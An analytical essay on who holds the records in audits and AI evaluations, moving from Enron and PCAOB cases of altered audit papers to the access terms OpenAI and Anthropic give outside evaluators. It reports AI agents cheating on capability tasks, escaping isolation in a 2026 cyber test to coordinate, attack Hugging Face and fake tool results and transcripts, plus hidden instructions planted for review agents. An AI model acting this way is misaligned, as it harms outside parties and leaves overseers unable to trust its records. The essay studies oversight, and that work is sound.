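Hiring an outside evaluator is the obvious way to stop AI companies from "grading their own homework", as Brundage and colleagues put it. If it also guaranteed sound records, nobody would need second writers, deposited hashes or neutral archives. The argument that organisational separation is enough rests on four premises:

1. A separate evaluator has no motive to alter its records.
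2. It alone controls them.
3. What it receives from the developer is true and complete.
4. It is competent to preserve what it has.

If all four are true, the conclusion follows, because the records were right at the start, nobody who could change them wants to, and nothing gets lost by accident. But separation doesn't guarantee any of the four. The evidence on motive is the oldest, since separate firms have audited companies' accounts for generations.

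### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen, one of the "Big Five" accounting firms, was the outside auditor of the energy company Enron. As Enron's financial difficulties became public in 2001, Andersen told its employees to destroy documents under its document retention policy, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005).

Andersen was a separate company from Enron, but it had its own reasons to worry about its files. When a client collapses, investigators want to know why the auditor approved the accounts, and the auditor's papers are often the best evidence of what it knew.

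A jury convicted Andersen under a law against corruptly persuading others to destroy or withhold evidence. In October 2002 Andersen received the maximum penalties, a $500,000 fine and five years' probation, according to the law firm Perkins Coie (2003). The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction on 31 May 2005. The Court wrote that the jury instructions "failed to convey the requisite consciousness of wrongdoing" (*Supreme Court Overturns Arthur Andersen’s Conviction for Destroying Enron-Related Documents*, 2005). Jurors could have convicted Andersen without finding that it knew it was doing wrong.

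The reversal did not clear Andersen's conduct. Perkins Coie (2005) points out that the Court avoided evaluating the conduct directly and ruled only on the level of culpability that statute requires. Although the case is therefore weak evidence that Andersen committed a crime, it does give good reason to think that an outside auditor may destroy records that others will soon want to see.

The retention policy makes the case harder to judge. A commentary on Mondaq, a legal news site, quotes the Court's observation that such policies are "common in business" and exist partly to keep information from others, including the government. An AI evaluator might sensibly delete raw transcripts 90 days after its report, because some contain dangerous instructions. Suppose the model causes an accident on day 60, and the evaluator realises that its report overlooked the six transcripts in which the model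 exceeded its permissions. Following the policy for another month would destroy the evidence of that mistake. The policy would be harder to abuse if deletion stopped as soon as anyone questioned the report.

### Auditors who altered their working papers

An audit's working papers record what the auditors did, what they found and how they reached their conclusions. The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, inspects audit firms by reading these papers. During an inspection, the audit firm has custody of the evidence used to evaluate it.

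Some auditors have abused that position. An undated tally in the PCAOB's *Enforcement Spotlight*, whose latest listed case is from February 2017, counts 33 disciplinary orders for failing to cooperate with inspections and 28 connected with failing to cooperate with investigations. Most of these orders involved improperly altered documents. The PCAOB used the orders to revoke the registration of 18 firms and sanction 53 people.

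The largest case in that list concerned Deloitte's Brazilian firm, which agreed to pay $8 million, the highest penalty the PCAOB had ever imposed (PCAOB, 2016). The PCAOB also sanctioned 12 of the firm's former partners and staff. It found that the firm had knowingly issued false reports on a client's 2010 accounts, then altered documents in connection with a 2012 inspection and obstructed the investigation that followed.

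Other auditors used simple methods. Staff at Raines & Fischer changed their computer clocks and printed documents to PDF to conceal new and modified papers from inspectors in 2020 and 2022, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB sanctions firm for deceiving inspection staff*. A file's date is weak evidence if the person who made the file also sets the clock. Accounting Today's *PCAOB levies biggest-ever individual fine on auditor* reports that another auditor added or modified around 80 papers before a 2021 inspection. The PCAOB (2025) permanently barred Heber Maughan for altering papers before two inspections and again during the resulting investigation.

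At PwC, an audit team checked a binder out of the firm's Records Center, and a team member named Khan arranged to replace a memo in it with a version that substantially revised the description of the team's work. Khan then gave the new memo to inspectors without mentioning the change, according to Going Concern's *PCAOB Doesn’t Take Kindly to Auditors Who Alter Audit Documentation*. The PCAOB barred him from registered firms for a year. The Records Center could have detected the switch if it had kept a copy of the original memo, or just its hash.

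These cases don't show how often auditors alter their papers. The PCAOB can count only the alterations it discovers, and its tally omits the number of inspections that found unaltered files. In most of the cases, the auditors seem to have been hiding gaps in their own work rather than helping a client. An AI evaluator could have the same motive to rewrite the instructions in transcript 217 after discovering they were ambiguous.

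### The retention rules after Enron

The US Congress responded to the accounting scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Prosecutors had used a law against Andersen that covered anyone who "corruptly persuades" others to destroy evidence, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Field Guidance on New Criminal Authorities* (2002). Section 802 of the new act added an offence that does not require persuading anyone. Under the U.S. Code, anyone who knowingly destroys, alters, conceals or falsifies a record to obstruct a federal investigation can go to prison for up to 20 years. The investigation need not have started, because the offence also covers acts "in relation to or contemplation of" one.

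Section 802 also requires accountants who audit public companies to keep their working papers for five years. Breaking this rule is punishable by up to ten years in prison, according to the U.S. Code's *Destruction of corporate audit records* (2021). Another part of the act required the PCAOB to set a minimum of at least seven years, so in practice auditors have to keep their papers for the longer period.

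The PCAOB's audit documentation standard, *AS 1215*, requires the auditor to assemble a complete and final file within 14 days of releasing the report. After that, nobody may delete or discard anything, but auditors may add material if they record the date, the preparer's name and the reason. The 14-day limit applied first to firms that had reported on more than 100 companies in 2024, and covers the remaining firms' audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. The PCAOB explained in the Federal Register (2024) that the shorter deadline "reduces the window of opportunity for improper alteration". It has approved amendments to the standard that take effect on 15 December 2026, but these do not change the retention rules.

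The standard also requires the file to be clear enough for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the work to understand what the team did and found. The file must include information that contradicts the final conclusion, as well as disagreements within the team and the basis for resolving them. If an AI evaluator followed the same rule and decided that the six transcripts resulted from ambiguous instructions, it would have to keep all six, along with any note from an analyst who disagreed.

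Even so, the auditor remains the custodian. *AS 1215* has been in force since 2004, so the alterations before the 2020 and 2022 inspections broke existing rules. The rule sets a date after which every change needs an explanation, but inspectors still have to discover the change. An AI evaluator that adopted the 14-day limit could make changes much easier to discover by depositing a hash of the file with an external witness on the day the file is closed.

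### Whether the evaluator alone controls the records

A separate evaluator often shares control of its records unintentionally, through a cloud account, a contract term or its need for access to the next model. Ghanem and Al-Bander add a problem specific to AI tools: an evaluator may be independent while its AI agent is not, because the agent may run on the developer's machines, use the developer's credentials or follow instructions hidden in the material it reads. If one of the 400 transcripts contained the sentence "mark this file as routine", a poorly protected review agent might obey it.

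Their audit protocol therefore includes a chart of who deploys, pays for, hosts and can instruct each party, including any AI agent that does the auditing. A third party can compare the chart with contracts, payment records and declarations of interest. The comparison would expose much of the shared control that an organisation chart leaves out.

However, if the evaluator were the only party with power over the files, nobody else could catch it changing them. The premise about control therefore helps only if the premise about motive is also true. Outsiders can't observe an evaluator's motives, but they can check whether someone else holds a copy or a hash of the files. A relying party should prefer an evaluator that has given up a little control by letting someone other than the developer hold one.

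### Whether the evaluator receives the truth

Even an honest evaluator with perfect control of its files can preserve only the information it receives. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of frontier AI companies. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At the highest level, they can rule out materially significant deception by the company. The researchers place the best current practice at level 1 and consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. By their account, no evaluator can currently rule out such deception, even if it is fully separate from the developer.

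An evaluator can receive false information even when nobody lies. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a package of guardrails, software that restricts what an AI system may do, that shipped with most of its rules silently unloaded. An evaluator who recorded the package's name and version would have documented a protection that was mostly not running, and attesting the package would not by itself have revealed the missing rules. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to record the configuration in force during the test, including which rules had loaded. Evaluators' own software can also introduce gaps. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent dropped some of a model's tool calls from its records.

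### Whether the evaluator can preserve its records

Separation has even less to do with competence. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes a prototype that checks an AI agent's proposed actions before they run and adds a line to a log file for each decision, execution, receipt and closing entry. When the prototype handled actions one at a time, the log recorded every step.

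Jing then had several writers add entries to the log at once. Some of the entries disappeared without an error message.

| Simultaneous writers | Log entries lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

Another 12 lines were torn, meaning that only part of an entry survived or that entries had run together. The software that read the log skipped such lines without warning, so a user would have needed a separate check to discover the damage. Nobody had attacked the log. It was append-only, but that rule protects entries already in the file, and these were not written intact in the first place.

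Jing fixed the problem with a lock that lets only one writer use the file at a time. The fix also wrote each entry in a single operation and had the system confirm that the entry had reached the disk. In five runs each with one, two, four and eight writers, the loss fell to zero, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

The percentages come from one researcher's prototype on one Windows computer, so they are weak evidence of how much an established evaluation harness would lose. The experiment is more useful as a warning that a log that works perfectly in a trial with one test may fail when eight run together, since evaluators often run tests in parallel to save time. If each of the 400 tests produced one entry in a log that lost 31.32%, about 125 entries would be missing, probably including one or two of the six that matter. Comparing the number of entries with the test plan would reveal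 a loss that large, but even a scrupulous evaluator that skipped this check might send the damaged log to an archive and describe it as complete.

### Grading an audit by its weakest part

All four premises must hold, so strength in one can't make up for failure in another. Ghanem and Al-Bander's scheme similarly sets an audit's grade to the lowest of its scores for control of the auditor (*P*), separateness of components (*S*) and evidence (*E*).

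The middle scale concerns mistakes that an auditing agent and the system it audits are likely to share. The agent scores 0 if it uses the same model, prompts, guardrails, tools and hosting as the audited system. It scores 1 if it uses a different version of the model but still shares tools, guardrails or hosting. It scores 2 if its model and tools come from a different vendor, even if both systems use the same cloud. To score 3, it must share no component that learned its behaviour from data, and it must have its own route to the data. If either side won't disclose its components, the score cannot exceed 1.

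To see what the scheme implies, Ghanem and Al-Bander modelled the audit of an AI agent that matches invoices to purchase orders and delivery records. They considered four faults that the agent had missed or concealed:

- a hidden instruction in a supplier's note that suppresses a warning
- a duplicate invoice with altered payment details
- an operator who rewrites the log afterwards
- secret coordination between the audited agent and the auditing agent

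The chance that an audit finds and reports a fault *f* is

*d*(*P*) × *c*(*S*, *f*) × *G*(*E*, *f*).

Here *d* is the chance that the auditor reports a fault it has found. Ghanem and Al-Bander set it at 0 for self-review, 0.6 for an internal team, 0.9 for an outside firm and 1 for an auditor appointed by a third party. The gate *G* is 1 if the evidence is good enough to reveal that kind of fault and 0 otherwise. Revealing the first two kinds of fault requires logs that the agent cannot alter, and revealing the other two requires records in which any later change is detectable.

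The catch rate *c* depends on how many of the auditor's mistakes have the same cause as the agent's. Suppose the agent misses 100 of 1,000 faults, 90 of them because of a flaw the auditor shares. The auditor misses the same 90 and catches nearly all of the other ten, which gives a catch rate of 9.9%. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume this 90% overlap when *S* is 0. As *S* rises to 3, the assumed overlap falls to 5% and the catch rate reaches 85.9%. The two exceptions are the duplicate invoice, which an automatic check always catches when *S* is 3, and a rewritten log, which tamper-evident records always expose.

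| Audit | *P*, *S*, *E* | Grade | Worst of the four faults | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, separate components, attested evidence | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% | 55.8% |
| Outside firm using the audited agent's model family, tamper-evident records | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% | 29.2% |
| Outside firm, separate components, attested evidence | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 77.3% | 83.7% |
| Regulator-appointed auditor, separate components, provider's own logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 0% | 46.5% |

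The internal team's worst result is 51.6% (0.6 × 85.9%). The outside firm with shared components gets only 8.9% (0.9 × 9.9%). The regulator-appointed auditor reports everything it finds and does well on the first two faults, but it can't detect a rewritten log or secret coordination from the provider's logs, so it scores zero on both.

In the table, the internal team does nearly six times as well as the outside firm because the two rows also differ in components and evidence. When both are the same, the outside firm does better, by 77.3% to 51.6%. That advantage comes entirely from the assumption that outsiders report 90% of what they find and insiders only 60%.

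These percentages come from a model whose parameters Ghanem and Al-Bander describe as "declared rather than measured", and they warn readers not to quote the results as expected detection rates for real systems. If separate components are assumed to achieve less, the internal team's worst result drops to 30.6% and the better-equipped outside firm's to 45.8%. The model also ignores false alarms and does not count faults that human auditors find themselves.

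The zero in the last row does not depend on the reporting or catch rates, but it does depend on the model's assumption that someone who rewrites a provider's log never leaves a trace an auditor could find. Real people make mistakes, as the sanctioned accountants presumably did, so it is safer to conclude that such an auditor can't count on finding a competent rewrite than that it never finds one.

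The gate can also make the model too optimistic, because none of the four faults involves a provider that fabricates records before anyone secures them. When Ghanem and Al-Bander add that fault, every audit without attested evidence falls to zero in the worst case. The outside firm with tamper-evident records would then do no better than the regulator-appointed auditor.

### Whether the three grades are comparable

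Taking the lowest of three scores makes sense only if a 2 on one scale is roughly as good as a 2 on another. Ghanem and Al-Bander admit they have not established this. Each scale is ordinal, so it ranks arrangements without measuring the distance between them. Splitting one level of the evidence scale into two could change an audit's grade even if the audit stayed the same.

The model contains examples of the problem. An audit with scores of 1, 2 and 3 looks weakest on control of the auditor, but the assumed reporting rate at that score is 60%, while the catch rate for the audit's components is 50.9%. For high-risk systems, the scheme suggests a minimum score of 2 on every scale. The internal team in the table doesn't meet that minimum, yet its worst-case result is better than the 45.8% of an audit that exactly meets it. Ghanem and Al-Bander compared all 1,158 pairs of score combinations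 with different grades, and in 62 of them the audit with the higher grade had the lower worst-case result.

They defend using the lowest score because someone who wants an undeserved good report can attack whichever part is weakest. This is convincing when a developer may be trying to deceive the auditor, but less so for accidental faults, which aren't aimed at the weakest part. Averaged across the four faults, the regulator-appointed auditor with poor logs scores 46.5%, not far below the internal team's 55.8%.

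The objection therefore weakens the case for the single grade more than the case for the scheme. Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to publish all three scores, and readers who have them lose little by ignoring the lowest-score rule. A regulator choosing an evaluator for the 400 tests would learn more from "outside firm, same model family, editable logs" than from "grade 0".

### What separation does that technology cannot

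Hashes and attested execution can protect transcript 217 once it exists. But people also have to design the test, read the transcript, recognise that opening the second folder was a violation and be willing to publish that finding. The best argument for separation is that it makes them more likely to do these things.

A developer's employees may have shares, bonuses and colleagues that depend on the launch. An outside evaluator has less to gain from a particular model's success and much more to lose if the public stops trusting its reports. Greenhouse reported in *Justices Reject Auditor Verdict in Enron Scandal* that Andersen lost its clients after its indictment and shrank from 28,000 US employees to a skeleton crew. The Supreme Court reversed its conviction too late to save it. Fear of a similar fate may tempt an evaluator to hide its own errors, but it also gives the evaluator a strong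 reason not to hide a client's, which no technical device does.

Separation also makes pressure easier to resist. A manager can move an internal tester to another project or tell them to drop a finding. If the developer asks an outside evaluator to do the same, the evaluator's staff can refuse without disobeying their employer. They may still lose the client, which is why Brundage and colleagues want alternatives to payment by the audited company, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit. Ghanem and Al-Bander's reporting rates are invented, but they represent a real difference between finding a fault and disclosing it, since preserving a transcript doesn't help anyone outside the company if employees are afraid to mention it.

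A separate organisation may notice things that the developer's staff have stopped noticing, and a cover-up requires people in both organisations to keep quiet. Technical checks also depend on outsiders, because someone has to compare the deposited hash with the file, and a developer that has changed its own file has no reason to make the comparison.

The altered working papers support both this argument and the case against trusting auditors. The PCAOB was able to punish those auditors because it was separate from them, could demand their files and could end their careers. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. If evaluators had to deposit a hash of each closed file with that body, its inspectors could check for later changes without storing confidential transcripts.

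## Who holds the records in AI evaluations today

Most outside evaluations of frontier models require the developer's agreement, and the terms of that agreement largely determine who holds the records. OpenAI described its usual terms in *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), part of a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks. It said it had given outside testers early versions of its o3 model and the final launch candidates. For pre-release results, testers needed prior approval or worked under nondisclosure agreements. OpenAI also had the final say on its system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model's tests and risks.

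OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three forms of third-party assessment. In one, outsiders review OpenAI's own methods, so OpenAI's staff presumably write and keep nearly all the underlying records. In 2026, several developers gave evaluators much deeper access, but deeper access has often meant reading records that stay inside the company.

### Tests run through the developer's servers

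METR, a nonprofit in California that assesses frontier models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It used its own tasks and harness and reached the model through an API, which lets outside software send requests to the developer's servers. Both METR and OpenAI could therefore have a record of each exchange. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire, and METR presumably had to rely much more on the company's word for those answers.

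The transcripts matter more than usual here because the main result depends on how someone reads them. METR wanted to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. But the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR put the time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and at more than 270 hours if it counts as success. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. A reader would need the transcript of a particular run to judge whether METR was right to class it as cheating.

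METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post. METR says it had an informal understanding that the review would check only for confidential material, and that it didn't change any conclusions as a result. METR could freely publish anything that depended only on public information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on nonpublic information, so it could have withheld part of the record without altering or removing METR's files. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

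According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR later assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement with Anthropic. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but the terms gave METR final approval of the text. This stopped Anthropic from publishing claims in METR's name that METR didn't accept, although METR may still have agreed to cuts.

### A risk report with a silent exit

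METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored the models.

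METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public information METR could disclose in its public report, which came out in May 2026. They received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements, which required it to submit some reports for approval. Agreements of the earlier kind were still in use a month later, when OpenAI approved the GPT-5.6 Sol post.

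Until a company approved the release of any of its non-public information, it could also withdraw for any reason without the public finding out. Readers know that four companies completed the pilot but not whether a fifth started it, just as someone given 394 transcripts may not know that there were 400 tests. Nothing in the published account suggests that a company withdrew, but the account would look the same if one had.

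METR let the companies redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. It told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgment. Some details that supported its main claims were removed without a note. METR also says that it depends on good working relationships with the companies, and that this affected which redactions it contested. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Readers can infer from these admissions that if the report is wrong about a company, it is more likely to be too favourable than too harsh.

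METR also drew on an exercise that tested Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents. According to 4o4-ai's *Red teaming Anthropic's internal agent monitoring systems*, Anthropic received the full 26-page report, while some METR staff received a redacted version. Most METR staff therefore knew less about the findings than Anthropic did.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require breaking into software through one specified weakness. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that they mainly wanted to find out how the test's scorer worked.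 They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so many looked for ways to falsify them.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. OpenAI chose the period they could investigate, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions to investigate. The investigators could not examine the agents' use of similar message boards in training since May, the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July, or OpenAI's handling of the incident.

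METR had earlier proposed much broader investigations, in which investigators would trace misbehaviour back to specific training runs and assess whether the planned fixes would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR accepted that this could take weeks or months and that narrower investigations could establish basic facts sooner. The six days at OpenAI produced a narrower investigation.

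#### Which records OpenAI supplied

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data. For the first two visits, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, it supplied an overlapping set of 1,196 for the third visit, which brought the total to about 1,300. It selected this set with a simple text search for agents that had used the main message board.

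The second set was better evidence, partly because it was larger and partly because anyone can check whether a transcript contains a particular phrase. A search for signs of an intrusion, by contrast, finds only the signs the searcher already knows about, and here the company under investigation did the searching.

OpenAI also supplied the contents of the message board, which included more than 70,000 messages and files, so the investigators could check the transcripts against a second record. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. With a sample of 100, the standard error of a 90% estimate is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or three percentage points, so the check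 could rule out very large gaps.

However, both lists came from OpenAI. The comparison was a good way to find accidental omissions, but it would have missed a deliberate one if someone had removed both an agent's transcript and its messages. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had done this, and OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted. METR also says OpenAI was forthcoming and greatly strengthened the work by supplying broader data.

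#### Whether the agents had changed the records

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained tool results that an agent had faked. The investigators found only fakes that were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Most of the transcripts were also missing a small amount of activity, partly because the agents' working environments sometimes reset and wiped recent history.

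OpenAI copied the message board's contents on 20 July, a week after the last events under investigation. OpenAI said that by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that hosted the board. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the messages, but they had no transcripts from those later days and could not be sure. A hash of the board's contents from 13 July, held by an outside witness, would have made it possible to check whether anyone had changed them afterwards.

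They couldn't reproduce the behaviour either. About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of an unreleased research model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it left the transcripts as the main evidence of how the model behaved.

#### AI agents as readers

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, far too much for three people to read in six days, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. About 5% of the attackers were also instances of GPT-5.6 Sol.

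METR found that these reading agents often adopted the perspective of the agent in the transcript. In one case, an attacker used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent-sounding description, and the reading agent did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. Another missed a large amount of data in an early version of a chart, and the investigators took some time to notice. The investigators saw no specific case of the model lying to them but were not confident they would have detected one. Mother Jones quotes one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that the reading agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

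METR took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also raised the investigators' processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens per minute. Without that help, they could have read much less of the evidence in the time they had. This case supports the view of Adan and colleagues, who classify evaluators that use free computing credits as having only partial control of their infrastructure.

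#### What the public could read

METR and Redwood could describe the general scope and terms of their work, and OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public version, so they paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted.

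That statement is useful, but it is the investigators' own judgment, and readers cannot check it. METR adds that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents influenced its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

### Accounts held outside the developer

Hugging Face had its own logs of the attack, from which its forensic team reconstructed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. OpenAI did not control those logs. As the victim, Hugging Face was not neutral, but it had no obvious reason to protect OpenAI.

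Hugging Face reported that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and OpenAI's transcripts support that date. Hugging Face's logs could also help test other claims, such as OpenAI's statement that it had not observed any agent successfully creating a Hugging Face account. But the logs cannot show what the agents were thinking or what they wrote to each other on the message board, so outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's records for that.

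Outside evaluators have also discovered incidents in their own tests. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two external testing partners had identified cases in which its models went beyond the intended limits of a cybersecurity evaluation. The partners recognised the problem before OpenAI did.

Nobody had set up Hugging Face's logs as a check on OpenAI's evaluation. If the agents had attacked only OpenAI's infrastructure, there might have been no account of the attack from outside OpenAI.

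### Records on devices that stay in the building

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to OpenAI for a pilot review of its internal monitoring. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers used OpenAI-issued devices that "never left the premises".

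OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and to let OpenAI redact sensitive information from it. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose those redactions. They said they expected more transparency in future.

This happened during the same weeks as the Hugging Face investigation and involved the same three organisations. The Hugging Face report has notes where important material is missing, but readers of the pilot summary can't tell whether the researchers never examined a missing subject or OpenAI removed it.

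OpenAI has a reasonable case for keeping the devices. Reuters reported that AI companies worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals, and a laptop full of internal code could be very valuable to a competitor. But any notes that exist only on those laptops are in OpenAI's custody, so if someone disputed the summary two years later, the evaluators might have to ask the company for their own working papers. OpenAI could keep the code on site and still let an outside party hold a hash of the full report, so a regulator could later check that it had received the same 61 pages.

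### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to embed independent evaluators with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements for the first phase with four organisations, according to the newsletter thezvi:

- *Apollo Research* will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will assess whether models might covertly work against their developers and whether anyone would be able to tell.
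- *METR* will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and error. It can set its own priorities within that run and sample the model's attempts at tasks and OpenAI's monitoring records.
- *Transluce* will spend six weeks reviewing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, which test whether models behave as their developers intend. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two plan a longer follow-up in early 2027.
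- *Goodfire* will analyse the internal workings of models to help monitor and debug training.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors will receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. OpenAI's software and staff produced most of these records before the assessors arrived. Apollo and METR will also create their own records when they run new tests. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will publish some findings. This makes its work look more like a service to OpenAI than an audit, and thezvi makes a similar point.

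#### Apollo's terms on redaction and attestation

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion. It may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. These terms are clearly better for readers than those of the July pilot because, although OpenAI can still withhold evidence, it can't easily hide that it has done so.

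Under a separate rule, Apollo cannot publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer told Apollo that someone had deleted six transcripts from an internal test. OpenAI could attest to the deletion, which would make it responsible for the statement, or it could refuse. If it refused, Apollo could look for the deletion in OpenAI's logs, provided it had access to the right ones. Otherwise, readers might learn that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, but not that it concerned deleted transcripts. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest misunderstandings, but it also gives the company a good deal of control over how its employees' evidence enters the record.

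OpenAI can also withhold material from Apollo. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that the permitted grounds are technical infeasibility, security risks and the protection of intellectual property. These grounds are broad enough to cover many legitimate secrets and probably some information that would embarrass OpenAI.

#### Objections and OpenAI's reply

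Many critics consider the access much narrower than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams.

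Slack messages matter to custody because they can reveal that other records exist. An assessor who doesn't know about a cancelled test won't ask for its transcripts, but might learn of the test from an engineer's complaint on Slack.

OpenAI had also recently fired three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for the outside organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He said Altman had earlier overpromised and OpenAI now wanted to withdraw the promise quietly. According to the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI's apparent reason for firing the three was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Thezvi does not say whether the firings were justified, but argues that they may make other employees less willing to share information. If so, assessors could lose evidence that no access agreement would replace.

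OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list and can get statements from OpenAI about things they have learned informally. Its head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, said the assessors had deep access to the tools and models most important for assessing key safety claims. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than METR had proposed.

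The reply is fair about industry standards, but OpenAI did not need one to decide whether assessors could read Slack, and Altman's promise had already provided a rough standard.

### Anthropic and Accenture

*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 18 September 2026) announces that the consulting firm Accenture will test Anthropic's models and safeguards from inside Anthropic. Faculty, an AI business that Accenture acquired, will lead the work. The evaluators should be able to watch models during training, speak directly to employees and check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. They will also be able to report incidents.

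Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic says the money is for building capacity in independent evaluation, but Accenture describes it more broadly as investment in AI safety, so it is unclear how much will pay for evaluators.

Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that more than 100 AI researchers published an open letter on the day Anthropic announced the arrangement. They asked that evaluators not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies, have no other significant business with them, and receive no payment that depends on their findings. Nothing in the announcement suggests that Anthropic will pay for favourable results. But Tom's Guide notes that the two companies have had a joint business group since they announced a partnership in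 December 2025, which seems hard to reconcile with the researchers' request that evaluators have no other significant business with the companies.

Anthropic says it chose direct funding because the work is important and urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. It also says nobody has settled what embedded evaluators should have access to or how they should report. The arrangement is not exclusive, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Anthropic plans to bring in other evaluators, and Accenture will work for other developers. A second evaluator would help most if it kept its own records of the same tests.

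One candidate is METR, which would use its own funding. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, which addresses the concern about money better than the one about personal ties.

### Comparison with *Frontier AI Auditing*

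In January 2026, before any of these arrangements began, Brundage and colleagues proposed giving auditors deep, secure access to non-public information. Their four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification that can withstand deception by the company.

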